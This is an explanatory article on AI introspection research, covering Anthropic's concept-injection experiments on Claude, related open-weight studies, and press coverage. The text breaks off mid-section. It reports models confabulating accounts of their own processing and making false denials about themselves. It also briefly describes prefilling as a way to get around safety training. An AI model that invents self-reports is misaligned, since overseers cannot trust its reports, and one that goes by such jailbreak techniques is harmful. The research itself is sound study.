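# Can frontier AI models introspect, and do weaker open models fail for lack of capability?

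## What does it mean to say that an AI model introspects?

In people, introspection is the ability to notice and describe what goes on in one's own mind. Researchers use the word more narrowly for AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model introspects if it accurately reports one of its own internal states, that state causes the report, and the model has not simply inferred the answer from text that an outsider could also read. The subject drew wide attention in late 2025, after the AI company Anthropic published experiments in which some of its Claude models appeared to do this some of the time. Smaller models from other developers often answer "no" to the same questions.

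Suppose a chatbot says, "I notice a thought about oceans." Some process inside the model may have detected ocean-related activity and produced the sentence. Imitation could produce the same sentence, because the model learned to write from text in which many people describe their thoughts. What chatbots say about themselves also varies by product. Scientific American's *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?* reports that most chatbots will probably say no when a user asks whether they are conscious, while Claude 4 called itself "genuinely uncertain". Differences in training could explain that contrast even if the models can observe the same things about themselves.

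A self-report is anything a model says about its own states, accurate or not. A confabulation is a plausible self-report that has no basis in the state it describes. For example, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times". It could not read anything aloud, and the account most likely came from human writers' descriptions of their own work. People confabulate too. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites psychological studies in which people gave invented accounts of their own mental processes, or failed to notice that an experimenter had swapped the outcome of a choice they had just made. Fluency and detail are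 therefore poor evidence that a self-report is true.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. As Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, the sequence passes through several dozen layers, one after another, and in each layer the model computes an internal state for every token. The state at one position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. Each state is a long list of numbers called activations. Olmo 3 32B, for example, has 64 layers with 5,120 activations per token in each, so a 100-token prompt produces about 33 million activations.

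The model uses the final state at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This procedure produces answers about the model's inner states in the same way as answers about the weather. If a model replies "no", we can infer that the token "no" was probable at that point in the text, but not why it was probable.

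### Training, and who can look inside

Developers first train a model to predict text, using billions or trillions of examples. This pre-training takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled role as an assistant.

Post-training gives the model that role. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates answers, and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents all three stages for one family of models. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the smaller Olmo 3 base model learned from about 6 trillion tokens, while preference training for one of its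 assistant versions used about 260,000 pairs of answers. Post-training uses far less data, but it shapes how a model talks, including how it talks about itself.

Post-training can also improve or worsen how well a model's answers reflect what its activations contain. Researchers measure those contents with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. Laubrock asked models whether statements, some containing a negation, were true. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until post-training corrected them. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average.

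Access to activations depends on the developer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download and modify. The developer of a closed model, such as Claude, keeps the parameters and lets customers send queries. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that they therefore could not repeat Anthropic's experiment on the original model, so they used open-weight models. Evidence about Claude's activations thus comes from Anthropic, and outside researchers run their checks on other models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by only several months, but introspection studies often use older and much smaller ones.

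### Four criteria

In the Anthropic experiments, Jack Lindsey added the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything, a method he calls concept injection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for the model's answer to count as introspective.

- **Accuracy.** The report must be true. A model that claims to know something it does not know fails here.
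- **Grounding.** The report must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model (the standard design) because training taught it the phrase. It has inspected nothing.
- **Internality.** The influence must run inside the model and not through text the model has already written. Suppose researchers steer a model to obsess about one subject. After a few sentences it may remark on the obsession, but it could have learned of it by rereading its own output.
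- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must register that it is in the state before it puts the state into words. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while they stimulate the units that push it towards the word "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and the push supplies the last word. The sentence is true and its cause is internal, but the model had no recognition of a thought about love until it finished the sentence.

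Lindsey claims only indirect evidence for metacognitive representation. He asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. Pushing the model towards the word "love" does not by itself make it answer "yes", so an affirmative answer seems to need some further step. Singh and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state passes a threshold. Such a rule would detect interventions reliably, and through a direct causal route, without monitoring the state as such. If they are right, no rate of correct answers can establish metacognitive representation, and researchers also need evidence about the mechanism.

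### Whether reading one's own output counts

Comșa and Shanahan propose a less demanding, "lightweight" definition. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This process may run through the model's own text.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that introspection requires privileged access. The process must yield information about internal states more reliably than a third party without special knowledge could get it using the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, shows them the thermometer when they wake, and asks whether they have a fever. The person's temperature causes their correct answer, but reading it off a thermometer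 isn't introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger, which a person can know about without observing their own behaviour.

Whether a model introspects when it infers its sampling temperature from its own output depends on which of the two definitions we use. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The software divides the model's score for every token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. The model has no direct access to the setting. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a setting of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote of hordes stampeding "for love hidden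 in quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature affected the sentence, and the model inferred the temperature from the sentence. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection, but Song and colleagues reject it because anyone who reads the sentence can make the same inference.

They also tested how well the inference works. They asked four newer models to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second study, each model judged sentences that it or another model had written. Accuracy was no better than chance, and no model did better on its own sentences.

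This weakens the temperature example even by Comșa and Shanahan's definition, which also requires accuracy, although they offered the example as an illustration and made no claim about how often it works. Perfect accuracy would not settle the disagreement over definitions, because a model that always inferred its temperature correctly from its own prose would satisfy Comșa and Shanahan and still fail the test of Song and colleagues. Lindsey finds the stricter definition more compelling. It is also more useful for anyone who wants to use self-reports, because asking a model about itself adds nothing if a second model can learn as much from the same text.

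Even privileged access may not be enough for introspection. Singh and colleagues point out that everything a language model does draws on its internal states. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its own activations, but no one thinks it is introspecting.

### Facts about oneself, current states and consciousness

A model can also know things about itself without reading its current state. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) recounts work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risk-seeking decisions and found that the models could describe this tendency when asked. The tendency is a lasting trait, and training may have stored a description of it. Lindsey still thinks an introspective mechanism is at least partly involved, because in a later experiment models could describe the tendency even when they had learned it only through a steering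 vector, a pattern added to their activations. When models predict how they would respond to a given scenario, he prefers to call this self-modelling or self-knowledge, and he would keep "introspection" for access to internal states. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) instead defines introspection as latent reasoning over a model's own policy, meaning its dispositions to respond, which makes self-prediction a central case. Because definitions differ, two studies can reach opposite conclusions about "introspection" without contradicting each other.

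Neither ability settles whether a model is conscious. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, which concerns the information available for reasoning and verbal report, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. Lindsey writes that his results could arguably count as evidence for a form of access consciousness but do not directly address subjective experience. Comșa and Shanahan use the term "internal states" instead of "mental states" so that their definition does not imply consciousness. The philosophical paper *Missing the Subject* objects that this makes the concept too weak, because current models lack a persisting subject to whom the states could belong, so even reliable reports would amount only to functional self-monitoring. This objection concerns what a successful report would mean for consciousness or moral status, not whether the reports are reliable,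 which experiments can measure.

### Why a small model might answer "no"

A model's denial that it detects an injected thought is as hard to interpret as a claim that it does. In one of Lindsey's trials, he injected the pattern for "ocean" and the model replied that it detected no injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had plainly reached the output, but the model either did not detect it or did not report it. Results from open-weight models are similarly uncertain. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an intervention in any condition. Such a result has four possible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same model.

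The simplest explanation for a model's failure to introspect is that it lacks the capability, because it cannot represent its own states or cannot read them out. Some of Lindsey's results fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did best, though capability did not strongly predict performance among the others. If the explanation is correct, a small model's "no" is not evidence about its internal states. Its overseers should then disregard its self-reports and examine its activations instead, and they could reasonably hope for better reports from more capable models.

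Alternatively, post-training may have taught the model to deny having inner states. Chatbots sometimes make false denials about themselves. When Comșa and Shanahan simply asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, it usually failed to recognise that it had one. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better. Such a "no" would be misleading, since the model could have answered correctly. The right response would be elicitation, getting a model to show an ability it already has through prompting, light training or a change to its activations. Developers would also have reason to stop rewarding the denial. A "yes" would deserve more suspicion too, because post-training could presumably also teach a model to claim inner states.

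Training may also never have taught the model to tell an altered state from a normal one. Concept injection does not occur in ordinary training, so nothing there directly rewards this skill. The information could be present in the activations without the model having learned to report it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap early in the pre-training of Olmo 3 32B. The researchers altered the model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked it which sentence it was. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model scored 11.1%, which is chance. In the finished base model the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%, so ordinary training closed most of the gap for this task. Where the gap remains, a model's "yes" or "no" deserves no weight until someone has trained the model on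 states they already know and measured its errors.

A learned denial and an inability to discriminate can look identical in a transcript, but they differ statistically. Sensitivity is how well a model tells injected trials from control trials, and the response threshold determines how readily it answers "yes". A model with a habit of denial has a high threshold, so it almost always says "no", but it is still more likely to say "yes" on injected trials than on control trials. A model that never learned to discriminate is about equally likely to say "yes" on both, as is a model that lacks the capacity, so low sensitivity in the answers cannot distinguish between those two explanations.

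Finally, the test may not measure introspection. A model's "yes" or "no" might show only whether something like Singh and colleagues' threshold rule was triggered. Scores also depend on the experimenters' choices, such as which layer to alter. In the finished Olmo 3 base model, accuracy was 89.6% when Rubin and colleagues altered the activations at the first layer and 37.7% when they did so six layers later, with the injection equally strong relative to the model's typical activations. If the test doesn't measure introspection, its scores give no reason to trust what Claude says about itself or to dismiss a smaller model. Anyone who wants to rely on a model's account of its own reasoning would then have to test that kind of account directly.

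## What did the experiments on Claude models show?

When someone asks a chatbot what it is thinking about, there is no independent record to check its answer against. Concept injection provides one, because the experimenter chooses the concept. Lindsey built three experiments on this method. In a fourth, he used the same patterns to measure whether a model can hold a word in mind on request. He tested nine Claude models, and the results below are from Claude Opus 4.1, except for a few comparisons with the others.

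### Making and injecting a concept vector

A concept vector is the difference between a model's activations in two situations. To obtain one for "all caps", Lindsey subtracted the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. The difference should represent whatever distinguishes the two prompts. When he injected this vector into Opus 4.1, the model reported an unexpected pattern and related it to loudness or shouting. He calls such examples cherry-picked because he did not choose the prompts and injection strengths at random. To measure how often the method works, he needed a procedure he could apply to any word.

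He took 50 random words, such as "dust", "poetry" and "satellites". For each one he gave the model a request of the form "Tell me about dust." and recorded its activations at the last token before the answer, when the model has read the request and is about to talk about dust. He did the same for 100 baseline words, averaged the results, and subtracted the average. If a(w) stands for the activations at one layer after the request about word w, then:

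v(dust) = a(dust) − the average of a(w) over the 100 baseline words

The subtraction removes what all the requests share, such as the form of the question, and leaves what is specific to dust. Lindsey takes the result to represent the concept because adding enough of it shifts the model's answers towards the word.

Lindsey then injected the concept by adding s × v(dust) to the activations at the layer the vector came from, where s is the injection strength. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers throughout the model. The addition starts just before the test question and continues at every later token, including those in the model's reply. The wording of the question is the same for every concept, so someone reading it could not tell which concept was injected.

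### The question and the scoring

In the prompt, the speaker first explains that they are a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, the researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

To count as a success, a response had to answer yes, name the concept or something closely related, report the detection before using the word, and stay coherent. The requirement to report detection first enforces the internality criterion. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, said that its state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. The model was right, but anyone reading its output could have reached the same conclusion.

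Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the responses. Its instructions were a little looser than the condition about order, since they allowed a response to report the injected thought and name it at the same time. For example, they accepted "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the concept. A model could complete that sentence simply because the injection pushed it towards the word, as in the "love" example. Any successes of this form are weaker evidence than a response that first reports an injected thought and then names it.

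### How often Opus 4.1 succeeded

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, or roughly ten out of 50. In 100 control trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The scoring was stricter for successes than for false positives, because a success required the right concept, while any claim of detection in a control trial would have counted as a false positive. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, but the exact rate is less certain because the standard error with 50 trials is about six percentage points, and choosing the best of many combinations of layer and strength tends to inflate the measured rate.

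These rates make a "yes" far more informative than a "no". If half of all trials contain an injection and every failure is a plain denial, a "yes" is almost certainly correct, but a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%. The model would then classify 60% of trials correctly, compared with 50% for a model that always answered "no".

Success peaked when the injection entered about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Injections in later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without recognising an injected thought, or recognise the thought only after saying the word. Because each vector was injected at the layer it came from, the peak may occur either because the model represents concepts most clearly there or because the remaining layers are best able to process what arrives from there.

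The model's success also depended on the type of concept. Lindsey made 50 vectors for each of several categories, and the model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It had some success with famous people, countries, concrete nouns and verbs.

Lindsey then tried vectors with no known meaning. Random vectors produced no detections until he made them as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model noticed an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors, made by changing the sign of every number, worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4. In both cases the words the model claimed to notice, such as "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern, and Lindsey suspects it made them up. The model can therefore detect an injection without correctly identifying what was injected. A vector's size alone does not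 explain detection, since concept vectors worked at a quarter of the strength that random ones needed.

### How it failed

Most trials failed. At low strengths the model usually denied detecting anything, as expected if the injection was too faint to notice. But it also missed some concepts at strengths sufficient for it to detect others, and Lindsey regards those cases as more genuine failures of introspection.

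In other trials, the injected concept appeared in the answer but the model still denied detecting an injected thought, as in the previous section's example of the calm and undisturbed ocean. Lindsey counts these as clear failures to demonstrate introspection, but says the model may have detected the injection while some other process, such as a tendency to refuse, kept it from saying so.

Strong injections caused a different problem, which he calls "brain damage". The concept took over the response. With "dust", the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see it. With "vegetables", it said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me" and seemed to lose track of being an AI model. At still higher strengths it produced garbled text. The usable range lay between these extremes and differed by concept, so no single strength suited all 50 words.

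Some of the variants that Anthropic trained to avoid refusals, known as "helpful-only" models, also gave false positives.

Even a successful response can contain made-up details. After an injection of "constellations", Opus 4.1 correctly reported the concept and added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared "vividly in my processing". In other trials it described emotional reactions to the injection. The experiment can verify only that the model detected something and named it correctly. The prompt mentioned thoughts and minds, which may well have suggested the other descriptions.

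### Ruling out simpler explanations

Adding a concept vector makes models talk about that concept anyway, so it is not surprising that a model talks about the right concept after saying "yes". The "yes" itself is harder to explain. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed*, Lindsey says the striking thing is "this one step of meta". His controls test whether something less interesting could produce the "yes".

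An injection might push the model towards "yes" in general, or make it less confident in "no". Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions to which the correct answer is no. Half were factual, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and half were about the model, such as whether it is human or can make phone calls. The injections did not make the model answer "yes" more often, and at strength 2 its answers stayed coherent.

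This rules out a push toward "yes" strong enough to overturn any "no". A weaker push could still matter, because some questions are easier to get wrong than others. The model has firm grounds for denying that it is human, but not for denying an injection that, according to the prompt, is as likely as not.

A second possibility is that the injection pushes the model to mention the concept, and that claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to do so. Lindsey tested this by changing the last line of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the injected word after either answer. Opus 4.1 still reported detecting a thought in nine of 50 trials (18%), and the transcripts were similar to the original ones. The model therefore does not seem to have claimed detection in the original experiment just because it needed an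 excuse to say the word.

Both controls used prompts that asked a direct question. When Lindsey left out the explanation of thought injection and asked "What are you thinking about?" or "What's going on in your mind?", Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 named the injected concept more often than the other models did. He considers these successes less impressive because an impulse to talk about the concept would be enough to produce that answer.

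Asking "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" removes that shortcut, and the result was weak. Opus 4.1 answered yes 20% of the time without an injection, and in 42% of 50 trials with one at the best layer and strength 2. Only two of the 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. The model described a sense of concert halls or amphitheaters after an injection of "amphitheaters", and said that something was happening with memory after an injection of "memories".

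Lindsey concludes that the original prompt strengthens an ability that may exist more weakly under other prompts. The main experiment's lack of false positives was specific to its carefully worded prompt, since the same model often answered "yes" to the vaguer question when nothing had been injected. Injecting a concept roughly doubled the rate of "yes" answers to that question, but the model almost never named the right concept. It may have detected a change it could not identify, or the injection may have altered its answers without any detection.

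### Telling injected thoughts from text

The vectors come from activations produced by a written word. Injecting the vector for "bread" might therefore make the model behave as if it had read "bread" in the prompt, so that it would be misreading its input rather than reporting a thought. The second experiment tests whether the model can distinguish an injected thought from text in its prompt.

Lindsey showed the model an ordinary sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly," and injected an unrelated concept only at that sentence's tokens. In one version of the prompt, he asked what word the model thought about when it read the sentence. In another, he asked it to repeat the sentence. In both, he told it to answer immediately. He ran 50 random sentence-concept pairs and counted how often a model got both answers right.

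He scored the first answer by giving Claude Sonnet 4 a list of ten words, including the injected one, and asking which was most closely related to the answer. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The second answer had to reproduce the sentence exactly.

Opus 4.1 could do both at intermediate injection strengths and within a certain range of layers. It did best at the same layer as in the first experiment. All nine production models scored well above chance, with Opus 4 and 4.1 ahead. The wording of the request therefore determined which information the model used, and the injection had not simply overwritten the text.

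Lindsey does not find this particularly surprising. Earlier research had shown that the middle and late layers hold representations more abstract than the words themselves, and models constantly select different information for different tasks. The model may use early layers to repeat the line and later ones to answer the question about its thoughts. Lindsey also noticed, without testing it systematically, that the Opus models performed substantially worse when he left out "Answer immediately".

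This experiment is weaker evidence of introspection than the first. The model has to name a concept, but it doesn't have to notice that the concept is out of place. A model that was pushed towards the word "bread" and could still read the sentence would give both correct answers.

### Disowning words put in its mouth

The third experiment uses prefilling rather than asking the model to report a thought. Prefilling lets a user write part of the assistant's reply. People sometimes use it to get around a model's safety training by starting a harmful answer for the model to continue, so it is useful for a model to recognise words it did not choose.

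Lindsey again showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but he filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Opus 4.1 normally answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

The model could have reached this answer in two ways. It could have reread the sentence and inferred that "bread" was an unlikely reply. Or it could have checked its activations from before the reply, which contain a prediction of what it was about to say, and found no "bread" there. To find out which, Lindsey added the "bread" vector at the tokens of the original sentence, before the prefilled word. This injection is retroactive only in that it changes how the model processes an earlier part of the conversation, while the text stays the same.

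With this injection, Opus 4.1 often accepted the prefilled word as its own. Injecting within a certain range of layers significantly reduced how often it disowned the word. Lindsey also injected other random words to check that the effect depended on the concept matching the prefilled word. He measured whether the model could still transcribe the sentence, to check that the injection had not replaced what it read. The effect appeared when the concept was present before the prefilled word, but not when he added the vector afterward, at the question about intention.

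The model's answers after the injection were false, because Lindsey had written the word. The error still shows that the judgement depends on earlier activations and not only on the text. The model also gave reasons for a choice it had never made. In one example it kept to a plausible explanation, but in the "bread" example its explanation was so strange that the model backed away from it. A self-report can thus depend on a real internal state and still include an invented explanation of where that state came from.

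The experiment rules out that the model recalculated its answer from the raw text alone, but it does not show that the model read a stored intention. Lindsey describes a spectrum between these two possibilities. An injection in the middle of the model could also change how the sentence seems to relate to bread, so that a fresh calculation would make "bread" look like a reasonable reply.

The effect was strongest for injections at a layer slightly more than halfway through Opus 4.1. Injections at the layer that worked best in the first two experiments did not produce it. Lindsey infers that the model uses different mechanisms for different tasks. Other Claude models also showed the effect, though generally less strongly.

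### Holding a word in mind

In the fourth experiment, Lindsey asked the model to write a given sentence, and nothing else, while thinking about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". In the comparison condition, he told it not to think about the word. He injected nothing in either condition, and measured how strongly the activations at each token of the sentence resembled the word's concept vector.

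His measure was cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size:

similarity = (a · v) ÷ (|a| × |v|)

Here a is the model's activations, v is the concept vector, and the vertical bars stand for length. The value is 1 if a and v point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. As a baseline, he calculated the similarity between the activations and vectors for unrelated words.

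All the models represented the word above the baseline when told to think about it. The representation was weaker when they were told not to, but in most models it still stayed above the baseline. Within a sentence, the signal usually came in short spikes at particular tokens, with no obvious pattern.

In Opus 4.1, the representation of the word had faded to the baseline by the final layer, which determines the next word, so it had essentially no effect on the output. In the older Claude 3 models it persisted, which Lindsey compares to an urge to say the word. He also offers a mundane explanation for the fading in Opus 4.1. A more capable model may be so confident about the next word of the sentence that this outweighs everything else.

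Incentives worked about as well as instructions. The model represented the word more strongly if the prompt promised a reward for thinking about it than if it threatened punishment. To check whether positive or negative wording near the word caused this difference, Lindsey tried sentences such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". He also promised a reward if he, the user, thought about the word. These prompts produced a much smaller difference or none, so the effect depends on the model being the one meant to think about the word.

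This is evidence of control, but Lindsey says it may not require introspection. The model never reports on its state. It may mark the coming sentence as a place where the word is relevant, using a mechanism it developed for following instructions to talk about a topic.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a later paper from the same research programme, introduces the Jacobian lens, a technique for finding activation patterns that dispose a model to say particular words. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the probability of every word, now or later in the text, and averages the effect over 1,000 prompts. The averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from its use in one context. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers, but the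 lens picked up words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" in the layers before the last few. When a model failed to suppress a thought it was told not to have, the lens picked up the word "damn".

According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can report these patterns and change them on request, but is less able to report other patterns. Its ability to report them is not wholly independent evidence, because the technique looks for patterns that models are ready to put into words. More surprisingly, the same patterns respond to instructions, and suppressing them impaired the model's complex reasoning but left it able to write fluently. This makes it easier to see how Opus 4.1 could name an injected concept or keep a word in mind, though how it notices that a concept does not belong is a separate problem.

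### The limits that Lindsey sets on his claim

Lindsey claims that current models have some functional introspective awareness, but that it is highly unreliable and depends on context. He also has reservations about his method. He used only one or a few prompts for each experiment, and other prompts could change the results considerably. Concept injection is artificial, so the results may misrepresent what models do in more natural settings. A concept vector made from requests about dust may also mean something more to the model than "dust", and researchers have no exact way to find out what.

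He also warns against reading too much into differences between the Claude models, because they vary in many ways at once. Outside researchers cannot easily resolve this. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of work on concept injection and found the results "fairly messy". He says it is up to researchers with access to the leading companies' models to show that those models really are different.

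The largest open question is the mechanism. Lindsey thinks it more likely that several narrow circuits each support one task, some by reusing circuitry unrelated to introspection, than that the model has a general faculty that monitors its thoughts and can answer any question about them. His experiments give no evidence of such a faculty. For the first experiment, he suggests an anomaly detector, a circuit that responds when activations differ from what is expected in that context. The detector would have to adjust to each prompt, because normal activations vary between prompts, and it may cover only some directions, since the model detects some concepts better than others. Training never included injections, so such a circuit must have developed for another purpose, which Lindsey has not identified.

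## How have these findings been reported and argued over in public?

On 29 October 2025, Anthropic published Lindsey's paper and a shorter summary for general readers, *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). The summary reported evidence for "some degree of introspective awareness". In the paper's abstract, Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent" and adds that it may develop further as models improve. Over the following year, reporters, researchers and forum readers gave these statements very different weight.

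### What the press kept and left out

Axios published *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) five days after the paper came out. The technology site VentureBeat covered the research at greater length, as did Transformer, a news publication about AI, in *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*. Brodsky also asked researchers at IBM what they thought of the research for *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*.

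| Report | Success rate | Question put to the model | Unverified details in the answers | Link to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Not given | Not described | Warns that models can imitate introspection | Credits Anthropic's "most advanced systems" |
| VentureBeat | About 20% | Whether it noticed anything unusual | Says the models often made them up | Sees "a clear trend" |
| Transformer | About 20% | Quotes the explanation of thought injection | Quotes the paper's warning about confabulation | Quotes Lindsey saying there is no clear trend line |
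| Brodsky | About one in five | Whether it noticed anything unusual | Says the models made some up | Quotes an expert who thinks it could grow with capability |

Axios wrote that the models answer questions about their internal states "with surprising accuracy" and that Claude Opus can describe how it reasons. In the main experiment, Opus 4.1 failed on about 80% of trials even at the best settings, and none of Lindsey's experiments tested whether the model could describe its reasoning. Lindsey told VentureBeat that people should not currently trust what models tell them about their reasoning. Axios made clear that the research was not about sentience, but it left out the success rate and the method, so its readers could not tell how limited the ability was.

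The other three reports give the rate, but VentureBeat and Brodsky misdescribe how Lindsey obtained it. They say researchers injected a concept and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, but the prompt first explained thought injection to the model. When the model was asked the vaguer question without that explanation, almost none of its answers suggested it was aware of the concept. Transformer quoted the explanation, so its readers could see how much help the model had.

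Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) makes the same mistake, claiming that nothing in the surrounding text hinted at anything unusual. Its headline also ties the 20% rate and the absence of false positives to the word "bread", but the article explains that these rates cover many concepts and that "bread" comes from another experiment. It also notes that the evidence is one paper from one laboratory studying its own models.

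VentureBeat and Transformer both featured Claude's report of an intrusive thought about "betrayal". The example sounds sinister, and it overstates the model's typical performance, because Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns of this kind. One of Transformer's readers complained that its subtitle quoted the sentence out of context, since Claude would write this only after someone injected "betrayal", and most other words would have made a duller headline. Transformer changed the subtitle. VentureBeat added that Claude "frequently" detected concepts such as "appreciation" and "shutdown". Both come from the examples that Lindsey calls cherry-picked, and he gives no success rate for them.

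Brodsky made the opposite error by listing "dust" among the imagined sensations that researchers had not mentioned. Lindsey had injected "dust", so the concept was present in the model's activations.

A more sceptical report, *LLMs show a “highly unreliable” capacity to describe their own internal processes*, took its headline from Lindsey's caveat and emphasised that models usually fail, which accurately describes a typical trial. VentureBeat's emphasis on the successes is also defensible, because it was surprising that Opus 4.1 succeeded at all without giving false positives.

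Forum readers disagreed even more widely. One person who shared *Signs of introspection in large language models* had often argued that asking an AI why it did something is a waste of time. An Anthropic employee who had commented on drafts but had not worked on the research took the results as a substantial reason to think that recent models have some subjective experience. Another reader compared an injection to a tap on the shoulder. A person who notices the tap may still be unable to feel their own heartbeat, and a model that notices an injection may likewise be unable to observe its ordinary processing. The main experiment can't rule this out, because Lindsey supplied every thought the model had to detect.

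### Stronger wording in 2026

Anthropic wrote more confidently in July 2026, when it summarised its research on the Jacobian lens. It calls the word-linked patterns the lens finds the "J-space", and says that if you ask Claude what it is thinking about, "it will tell you what's in the J-space". The sentence gives no success rate. It also concerns a different ability from the one in the question that the 2025 paper left open, though readers could easily mistake it for an answer. A model can put such a pattern into words without noticing anything unusual.

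The summary also compares these patterns to human brain activity that is "consciously accessible". Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, writes that reactions were polarised and that both supporters and critics often took Anthropic to be claiming that its models are conscious. According to Bergmann, Anthropic was actually drawing an analogy between the patterns and one prominent model of conscious thought.

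By November 2026, a year of further research had made the interpretation of the original experiment more contentious. Singh and colleagues had concluded that the evidence did not establish that language models monitor their own states. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) accordingly separates the observation from the interpretation, saying that models could "at least sometimes" detect and describe injections and that this "looked a lot like introspection". It also notes that scholars disagree about human introspection, which some link closely to consciousness and others consider an elaborate illusion.

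### From two models to a trend

Many readers concluded that introspection is an ability of the largest models and will grow with them. One press report, headlined *AI is becoming introspective*, presented this as a warning from Anthropic. VentureBeat suggested that future models might reach human-level reliability if the pattern continued. Brodsky wrote that larger models had shown stronger signals, but Lindsey did not compare models by size. He listed them by release date, an order he says largely matches their capabilities.

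The paper gives some grounds for this conclusion. Lindsey writes that the results of Opus 4 and 4.1 suggest that introspection "is aided by overall improvements in model intelligence". He also recommends careful monitoring of "the trend toward greater introspective capacity in more capable models", in a passage that Transformer quotes. But when he compares the models directly, he reports that, apart from Opus 4 and 4.1, performance "does not strongly correlate with model capability". He also told Transformer that "there's not a clear trend line".

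The case for a trend therefore depends heavily on two models. They are successive versions of the same product, so their results may have the same cause. For example, a change to Anthropic's post-training shortly before Opus 4 could have made such questions easier to answer, which would explain why both models stand out even if general ability played no part. Lindsey says it is unclear whether the differences among the assistant models come from pre-training, post-training or both.

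Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy, a researcher at IBM, told Brodsky that awareness in this technical sense could still grow with capability, because a model with richer internal representations has more structure with which to detect that something is off. This is plausible, but the same reasoning would apply to noticing a strange word in the prompt, which requires no introspection.

### Why training might not produce introspection

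In his December 2026 review, Shiller says nobody should assume that current training is likely to produce introspection. The argument starts with what each stage of training rewards.

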